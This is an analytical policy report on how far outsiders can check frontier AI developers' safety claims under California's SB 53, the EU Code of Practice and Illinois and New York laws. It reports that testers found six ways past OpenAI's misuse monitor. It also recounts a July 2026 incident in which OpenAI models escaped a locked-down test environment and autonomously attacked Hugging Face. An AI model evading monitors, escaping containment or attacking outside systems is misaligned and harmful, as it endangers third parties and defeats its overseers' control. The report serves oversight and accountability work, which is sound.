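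The words "near-final, representative version" are useful because they show that Irregular and Apollo Research did not test exactly what OpenAI released. But OpenAI does not give the checkpoint's date, list what changed afterwards or explain how it decided that the version was representative. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview also shared a name, though one was much stronger than the other.

OpenAI identifies the model in its own hacking tests only by its product name, so a reader can't tell whether it tested the final model, an earlier checkpoint or a helpful-only version. In the biology section, GPT-5.3-Codex refused or held back on 8.3% of one set of questions, which suggests that OpenAI did not use a helpful-only version for that set.

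Differences in software complicate Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.3-Codex with older models. On simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 86% of the time, GPT-5.2-Codex 68% and GPT-5.2-Thinking 100%. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding software but used its own software for at least one of the older models. This may partly explain why GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower than GPT-5.2-Thinking.

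Testers ran the monitor with older coding models. They could still learn a lot about the monitor, because it is a separate model that reads users' requests and the coding model's answers. They found six methods that defeated it on all six sample requests. OpenAI discloses which models the testers used and acknowledges that it changed the monitor's settings and the underlying policy during the tests. It does not expect a newer coding model to change the results much. AISI's test is a partial check, since it used GPT-5.3-Codex itself with the monitor on, and AISI also found a way past the safeguards.

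OpenAI's card also mixes up two versions. In its table of simulated networks, GPT-5.2-Codex passed a scenario called "Leaked Token" and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed it, but the text below the table says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed. The overall pass rates agree with the table, so the text is probably wrong. OpenAI repaired this scenario after finding an unintended weakness in it during the GPT-5.2-Codex release, but does not say whether it reran the older models. If it did not, the older and newer models may have been given different versions of the test.

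This is only one card, and other developers may label their results more or less carefully. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all reported scores on a hacking test by Irregular. To compare their models, Epoch AI had to ask Irregular to confirm that the scores were comparable. Where OpenAI's system cards contained several scores for the same model, Epoch AI used the most recent.

Reuel and colleagues found that model names were inconsistent even in results from ordinary benchmarks. Their sources might call one model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", so they had to build a system to match the variants before they could gather a model's results in one place. But "gpt-4-0613" refers to a version from a specific date, while "gpt-4" could refer to different versions at different times, so merging the two may hide a real difference.

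Even an exact version label depends on the developer's honesty, because outsiders usually can't inspect the model behind an online service. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two ways to check it. A provider could use cryptography to prove which version its computers are running. Outsiders could also, without the provider's help, send a model the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in its answers. But a provider that guessed the questions could tune a new version to answer them like the old one.

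## Whether a claim about a risk threshold can be checked

Even a reader who knows exactly which version of a model was tested may be unable to check the developer's claim that it is below a risk threshold. SB 53 gives the public too little information to judge, because developers set their own thresholds and publish only summaries of their results. The Code gives the AI Office most of the evidence, but developers set the thresholds under it too.

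### Four premises behind the claim

An outsider can check the claim "this model is below the threshold" only if four premises hold:

1. The developer defined the threshold in a way that a test can measure.
2. The test drew out the model's full ability.
3. The developer stated a rule that leads from the score to the threshold.
4. Someone else could repeat the test.

Suppose a company sets a cyber threshold at "substantial help to an unskilled attacker". It tests for this with 100 private hacking tasks and uses a score of 50% as the cut-off. Its new model solves 42 tasks without tools and 55 with a command line and web search. The company writes in its system card that the model "remains below our cyber threshold".

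A company can measure whether a model reaches the cut-off, but not directly whether it gives "substantial help". The company therefore needs a reason to think that a model that solves 50 tasks gives such help and one that solves 40 does not. For example, it could have watched novices attempt an attack with several older models whose scores it knew.

Real attackers have command lines and web browsers, so 55% is the better estimate of what the model could do for them. Even that may be too low if the testers allowed only one attempt per task.

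If the company's rule is that the highest score counts, its claim is false. If a panel of staff instead weighs all the evidence, it might find that the model had looked up published solutions to 15 of the tasks. Dropping those tasks would leave 40 successes out of 85, or 47%. That could justify calling the model below the threshold, but a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether the panel had a good reason or was making an excuse.

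Chance also affects the scores. With only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 42% runs from about 33% to 52%, so even the lower score does not clearly put the model below the cut-off. To allow for this, the company could add a safety margin of, say, ten points and treat any score of 40% or more as reaching the threshold. The model would then reach it with or without tools.

Outsiders cannot repeat the test because its tasks are private. They can only write their own tasks and argue about whether those are as hard as the originals. If they could repeat the test, they would find the 55% figure whether or not the company published it.

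### What each regime supplies

According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), SB 53 requires large frontier developers to set and evaluate thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. But the statute does not require the thresholds to be measurable. The company in the example could drop the 50% figure from its framework and keep the phrase "substantial help".

Measure 4.1 of the Code is stricter. For each of the four risks that every signatory must assess, it requires measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. But the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues does not define "measurable", and the signatory still chooses the cut-off. It could choose 90%, though it would have to justify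 to the AI Office why risks below that level are acceptable.

SB 53 sets no standard for elicitation or safety margins. Under the Code, a signatory whose likely attackers have tools could not rely on the 42% figure alone, and it would have to include a safety margin.

SB 53 can be quite strict when a developer has written a clear rule, because the developer must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" its framework, in the words of the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If the company had promised that the highest score would count, it would break the law by relying on the 42%. But almost any decision would comply if it had promised only that experts would weigh the evidence, which gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

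The vague wording of Google's framework leaves the company room to decide when an update needs new evaluations. Google promises them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Google gave two answers, neither of which an outsider could check. It first said that the existing evaluations applied, and later that additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch, according to Gallagher's essay on the group's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

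Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, a signatory must give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, including its safety margins. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The company in the example might write that its justification would fail if the model solved half the tasks with publicly available tools. An official could then ask for the results of the run with tools, and because the model solved 55% of the tasks in that run, the company would have to update its Model Report.

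Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code of Practice gives the public a right to repeat a developer's safety tests. SB 53 does not require developers to say to what extent outsiders could repeat them, and the Code lets developers give the test materials only to the AI Office.

### OpenAI's threshold claims for GPT-5.3-Codex

In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI claimed that the model was below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which it defines as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI based this claim on two evaluations. In the first, the model had to reproduce code changes from a large internal repository, and hidden tests graded the result. In the second, it had to explain 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model scored about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex on the first and slightly lower on the second.

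OpenAI describes a type of employee but does not state in the text what score such an employee would get or what score would count as High. The model had one attempt at each of the 20 problems, so more attempts might have raised its score. Outsiders cannot repeat either test because both use OpenAI's private code and records. A reader can reasonably infer that the new model is no better at this work than the previous one, but this supports OpenAI's claim about the threshold only if its assessment of the previous model was correct.

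The biology results show why a developer needs a rule for combining tests. GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the median expert on a set of questions about laboratory protocols, but above the median expert's 22.1% on a set about virology. Someone could cite the protocol result to argue that the model was below the threshold, or the virology result to argue the opposite. OpenAI avoided the problem by treating the model as High for biology anyway.

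OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity. In November 2025 it had written that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach the High threshold, but that it expected models to do so soon. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI uses three tests as early warnings: professional-level hacking challenges, a public benchmark of real web vulnerabilities called CVE-Bench, and its own simulated networks.

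OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass all three, so the company treated it as High while admitting that it had no definitive evidence for that rating. The model solved none of the multi-stage challenges in another test by the security company Irregular, which is some evidence against the rating.

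The cut-offs are hard to reconstruct. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for High. It measures consistency with CVE-Bench, on which GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%. If this test decided the rating, the cut-off lay between those scores. But OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The pass rate on the simulated networks rose from 53% to 80%, a clearer difference that may have mattered more.

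A precautionary rating like this is easier for outsiders to accept than a claim that a model is below the threshold, because the developer takes on extra duties instead of avoiding them. In this case, though, people soon disagreed about what those duties were.

### The dispute over the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to put safeguards in place before releasing such a model.

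OpenAI had added safeguards against misuse by customers, including refusal training, a conversation monitor and identity checks for people who often used the riskiest functions. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities while the company uses it internally.

The Midas Project argued that the framework required these safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks, so the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law as well as its own policy. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its "compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

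OpenAI based its defence on a note in the system card. In it, the company wrote that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High cyber rating required misalignment safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when a model with that rating also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, citing proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

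Critics rejected this reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he did not find the documents ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before releasing the model.

OpenAI's interpretation also depends on the claim that the model was below the level of autonomy that would have triggered the safeguards. Outsiders can't check this claim either, because OpenAI had no measurable threshold for that level. In the same card, OpenAI admits that it has no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks.

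The other evidence on autonomy is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. But the center's experts were using the model, so their finding does not show how well it would have worked alone. The model also failed Irregular's multi-stage challenges, which is evidence against strong autonomy.

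If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI probably did not meet the requirement. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but it reviewed what the models did only after they had done it. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring did not prevent harm well enough to satisfy the standard for internal deployment.

The legal question therefore depends mainly on the framework's original wording. If the text clearly required misalignment safeguards, OpenAI could hardly avoid following it by explaining on release day that it had meant something else. An ambiguous text would make the attorney general's case harder. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to choose its own plan, follow it and describe it honestly.

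The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan (2026) mentioned no finding or penalty when the dispute came up again in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*.

### The argument over "Critical"

In July 2026, OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a locked-down test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity. Several experts told Nolan that the attack appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical, the highest level.

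A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

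Calvin and Johnston both thought the models probably qualified as Critical. Johnston pointed out that the models had worked independently for a weekend, trying different lines of attack and chaining several previously unknown exploits. But he conceded that the wording left room for argument. The attack might not have involved the most severe flaws, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. It also targeted only one company, while the first route to Critical requires many targets. The second route seems to fit better, but somebody would have to decide whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the strategy was new.

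The models had shown what they could do against a real company, and experts still couldn't say for certain whether they had reached the threshold. A more precise definition of the threshold would have helped more than a better test, although evaluators usually worry that a test has failed to draw out a model's full ability.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models had reached Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Johnston also returned to the February dispute. He said the models had reportedly operated independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer claim that they lacked the long-range autonomy that would trigger misalignment safeguards.

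Even after a Critical rating, outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises to halt only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it sets that standard itself.

### How developers can change a threshold

A developer can also change the threshold. According to Mayer Brown, SB 53 requires a large frontier developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change. A company could therefore arguably raise its threshold from 50% to 60%, release the model that scored 55%, and publish the new threshold and its justification four weeks later. This would be legally risky, because in the meantime its website would show a threshold it no longer used.

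Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full text of each new version of a signatory's framework with a changelog, so it can compare versions itself. At least once a year after a model reaches the market, signatories must assess whether their framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it, and record any failures and the reasons for them. Measure 1.4 does not require them to send that assessment to the AI Office, but they must keep evidence of their key decisions in case the Office asks for it.

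A measurable threshold makes breaches easier to spot. In August 2025 xAI published a rule that it would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test, Gallagher reports. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a coding model. Anyone could compare the two numbers and judge that argument. In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria and a safety margin to each risk, and it did not publish an explanation for the change.

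### *Silent Revision*

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study by a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often developers tell readers about changes to their safety frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of frameworks from twelve developers, seven of which had published at least two versions. Zhu then traced commitments through twelve revisions by those seven companies, producing 710 entries.

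Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone reading only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Some changelogs and announcements mentioned the relevant group of commitments without giving the direction or substance of the change. Zhu's strict measure counts these changes as silent, and the lenient measure does not.

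Developers had published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were all by xAI.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict measure | Silent, lenient measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
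| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

One silent change under the strict measure concerned Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company had defined the threshold as progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. Version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates", which made the threshold harder to measure, although the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta, by contrast, listed a major change in its changelog when it replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models.

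Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The revisions also added 173 new commitments. When these are included in the material changes, the share falls to a little under half.

Zhu also found that developers were less open about weakenings, but the evidence is fairly weak. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. The strict gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

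Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first pass of coding and the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models agreed well on which changes were material, but much less on whether a developer had announced them. On the second question, two further Claude models had agreement scores with Zhu's codes of about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about partly announced changes, so the lenient figure of 30% is safer to rely on than the strict 64%.

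Zhu argues that both regimes require the wrong document. A justification explains why a framework changed rather than what changed, and a company can satisfy the Code's changelog rule with broad descriptions. Zhu would instead require developers to list every material change and its direction. This would take developers little effort, since a marked-up copy of the old text would provide much of the information. Zhu examined a revision that Anthropic had published in that form. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but the accompanying prose left two of them unclear or unmentioned.

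### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of its largest revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0. Version 2.2 said that if a model became too capable for the company's security, Anthropic would pause training until it had put stronger protections in place. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed only if it is ahead of its competitors and has clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model.

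Anthropic explained this change at length, and Zhu counts it as announced. But the announcement left out some smaller changes. Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It gave a new schedule for risk reports, but did not mention that it had also dropped its commitment to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", its measure of training scale. In total, 56 of the 86 material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one, and 26 added a new one.

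Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said one reason for the rewrite was that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But if a company must stop work when a model crosses a threshold, the staff who judge the results have a strong reason to find that it hasn't, so outsiders have more reason to want the evidence.

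SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to justify this rewrite, because the company meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025. Gallagher criticises the framework as thinner than the scaling policy, saying it sets risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic revised thresholds in the framework in March, June and July 2026 and listed the changes in a changelog. But Zhu found that it had removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers could not compare the old thresholds with the new ones.

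OpenAI also has two frameworks now, its Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May. This may explain why in February Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding under SB 53, but in July called that framework voluntary. If only the newer framework counts under SB 53, California may be unable to enforce OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model unless OpenAI repeated the promise there. Zhu's collection, which includes documents from as late as July 2026, contains no new version of the Preparedness Framework with the clearer wording that OpenAI promised in February.

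## Who checks the reports, and the penalties for breaking the rules

Developers mostly base their threshold claims on private tests, so a false claim may go undetected unless someone with access to the results, such as an outside evaluator, auditor, employee or regulator, finds it. The Code requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California requires neither and relies on a ban on false statements, whistleblower protections and fines of up to $1 million. The European Commission can impose far larger fines and examine the model itself.

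### Outside evaluators

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. The developer must also summarise third-party involvement for each new model. If it used no third parties, it could say so and still comply, provided its framework did not promise more.

The statute text that AGORA reproduces does not define "third-party evaluator", so the term could cover a government institute with its own budget or a contractor that gets most of its income from the developer. The developer does not have to name its evaluators or publish their findings.

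Signatories to the Code have a real duty to bring in outsiders. Appendix 3.5 requires them to have qualified, independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to their own staff, unless one of these exceptions applies:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question.
- The signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. The signatory must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

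To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the signatory for money, operations or management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. A fee for one evaluation probably does not make a large laboratory dependent, but a small firm whose one big customer is the signatory would have trouble meeting this test. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security.

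The Code also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a signatory that first ran a public call of the same length would have to open the call about eight weeks before launch.

The exception for a failed search for outside testers could become important because few organisations have the right expertise. A signatory that uses it must explain why in its Model Report to the AI Office. Officials can then ask whether the signatory searched early and seriously, but the public may never learn that no outsider tested the model.

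Free model credits can also compromise an investigator's independence, though less obviously than a fee. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated the agents' behaviour. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reposted by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that the work used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as the attackers. METR couldn't spend the credits on salaries, but an investigator that needs a company's goodwill to do its work has some reason to stay on good terms with it. An ordinary evaluation before release may cost much less.

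### From California's audit clause to Illinois

An evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks whether the company followed its rules. San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* described SB 53, then still before the legislature, as requiring companies to take part in third-party audits. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required these audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing it.

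Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, brings back an audit requirement. It otherwise follows SB 53 so closely that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state-level model. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July and says the audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law".

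Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later. The audit, as set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, works like this:

1. The developer chooses and pays an auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
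2. The developer gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must explain the audit's methods and list the people who worked on it.
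4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

How much an audit would help with a threshold claim depends on what the company promised in its framework. In the previous section's example, a company's model solved 42 hacking tasks without tools and 55 with them, against a cut-off of 50. An auditor who compared the published summary with the company's records could discover the run with tools. If the company had promised to count the highest score, the auditor would have to report a deviation. But if it had promised only that experts would weigh the evidence, the auditor might confirm that they had done so and find nothing wrong.

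The Act does not require the auditor to repeat any test or judge whether the threshold is sensible. It gives the auditor access to "materials", which a developer could argue do not include the model. The audit is therefore a better way to catch a company that misreports its results than one that tested its model badly.

The Illinois rule on independence is also narrower than the Code's. It bars financial interests, such as shares, but does not expressly bar an auditor that earns most of its revenue from one developer. Audits must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may fill some of that gap.

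A smaller provision in Illinois requires the summaries of risk assessments to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This may also help outside researchers gather scores from many companies and spot unusual ones, although a company could still leave out the settings needed to interpret the scores.

The start date for these summaries is less clear. National Law Review lists 2028 for transparency reports in Illinois, but the Act sets that date for frameworks and audits and gives no separate date for transparency reports. The Act as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027. The difference should matter little to a company that already publishes the same report for California.

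### New York's RAISE Act and California's laws of 2026

New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to SB 53. The main check it adds is an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers. Its staff may notice a thin or inconsistent report sooner than an attorney general with many other duties. But New York does not require developers to hire an outside evaluator or auditor, so the office may have to rely largely on what companies submit.

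In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes the SB 813 framework as voluntary. In it, McNerney, who wrote the bill, says it "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of the Governor's expert panel by establishing independent evaluations.

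SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks. By the same date, it must set procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or fail to keep proper records. The agency must consider each applicant's methods, staff and independence. An organisation may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the outcome.

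The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly makes it optional for developers to hire one of these organisations. The organisations do not have to publish what they find about a model. Their annual reports to the agency and legislature cover their methods, governance and funding, but not the results of particular assessments. A company could commission an assessment and keep an unfavourable result private, as long as it did not mislead anyone about it.

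SB 813 does give developers one reason to pay for an audit, since it might help them show a court that they took care. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a public register of compliance auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered AI audits. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

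An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. Legislators narrowed this rule, and the enacted version bars auditors only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor could apparently join the company soon after finishing, although a general ban on relationships that would impair independence might still apply.

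SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an outside laboratory that only measures a model's hacking ability may not have to register, because it is not auditing compliance.

| Rule | Compulsory outside check | Subject of the check | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | None | The developer states how far outsiders took part | January 2026 |
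| Code, for signatories | Independent evaluation, with two exceptions | The model's systemic risks | August 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | None by a private evaluator or auditor | A state office oversees developers | January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual independent audit | Compliance with the framework and reporting rules | January 2028 |
| SB 813, California | None | Designated organisations can assess a model's risks if a company hires them | Criteria due by January 2028 |
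| AB 1405, California | None | Registered auditors can assess compliance if a company hires them | January 2029 |

### The ban on false statements

California does not require an audit, so it depends heavily on its ban on misleading statements by companies. For large frontier developers, the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and about whether they follow their own frameworks. It also applies outside transparency reports, so a chief executive's comments in an interview or on social media could break it.

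The good-faith defence works only if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the company with the hacking test publishes only the score of 42:

- If an employee copied it from an old spreadsheet without knowing about the run with tools, the company acted in good faith. Whether it acted reasonably would depend on how carefully it normally checked its figures.
- If managers knew about the score of 55 and hid it to make the model look safe, the defence should fail.
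- If the company wrote that "our experts judged the model to be below the threshold", and they did, the statement would be literally true. The attorney general would have to show that it still misled readers, perhaps because it concealed the higher score.

A company that reports a judgement by its own staff is probably the hardest to prosecute, and many threshold claims take that form.

Legislators added the good-faith defence late in the drafting, according to the analysis for the California State Assembly. They had a reasonable case for it, because tests of dangerous capabilities are uncertain and a company that could be punished for every honest mistake would have a strong incentive to disclose as little as possible. But the defence makes enforcement depend on internal evidence, such as emails and test logs, because the public report will rarely show what managers knew.

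SB 53 does not give the attorney general a specific power to demand those records or to test a model. The office can use its general investigative powers under other California law, but it first needs a reason to look, which would often have to come from an employee.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who ran the hacking test with tools would probably qualify. SB 53 does not cover employees without those responsibilities, such as a salesperson who heard about the test, but California's general whistleblower law may still protect them if they report a breach of the statute.

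The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. These protections do not cover reports to journalists. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the company has violated SB 53. A misleading system card could therefore justify a report even if the model was safe.

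Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give an employee who reports monthly updates on any investigation, and share reports quarterly with officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

If a company punishes a covered employee for making a report, the employee can sue and, if they win, ask the court to award legal fees. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons. This favours employees considerably, because companies can rarely meet that standard.

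These protections do not cover contractors, because legislators removed contractors from the bill. This is a significant gap for safety testing, because hired testers like those who attacked OpenAI's conversation monitor may be best placed to know that a published result is wrong. They might lose their next contract if they spoke up.

The EU's whistleblower protections are broader than California's. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and the directive covers contractors as well as employees. Signatories to the Code also agree not to retaliate against workers who report concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. However, a tester in San Francisco may find it difficult to use the European protections against an American employer.

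From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. This may show whether employees are reporting concerns, but probably not which companies they complained about.

### Penalties in California and other states

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Legislators had earlier planned a maximum of $10 million. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

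SB 53 sets no civil penalty for frontier developers with less revenue, even though its reporting duty and its ban on false statements also apply to them.

The fine is small for the largest companies. One with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The total could rise if a company committed many violations, but the statute has no rule for counting them. Three false scores in one system card might count as three violations or one. A report that arrived 22 days late would probably count as one violation, because SB 53 has no daily fine.

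A public finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more than the fine, because customers, investors and government buyers might react. This deters lying only if companies expect to be caught.

Illinois uses the same $1 million ceiling for a first violation but allows up to $3 million for each later one. It also penalises a company that skips its audit. New York has the same two ceilings. These amounts remain modest next to those in Europe:

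| | California's SB 53 | Illinois's SB 315 | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that can face a fine | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General, through the courts | Attorney General, through the courts | European Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
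| Express power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex gave California a possible first case, but Nolan had reported no penalty by July 2026. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had warned that without third-party verification the law might be "enforced only in fairly egregious" cases. This seems plausible because even a complaint based on OpenAI's own published words depended on ambiguous wording and on internal judgements that outsiders couldn't examine.

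### What the European Commission can do

The Commission has had much stronger tools since August 2026, and it works through the AI Office. The AI Act lets it act in roughly this order:

1. It can demand documents and other information from a provider. A wrong, incomplete or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.
2. If the information is not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts and require access through an online interface or other means, including source code.
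3. It can require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules or refused to cooperate.

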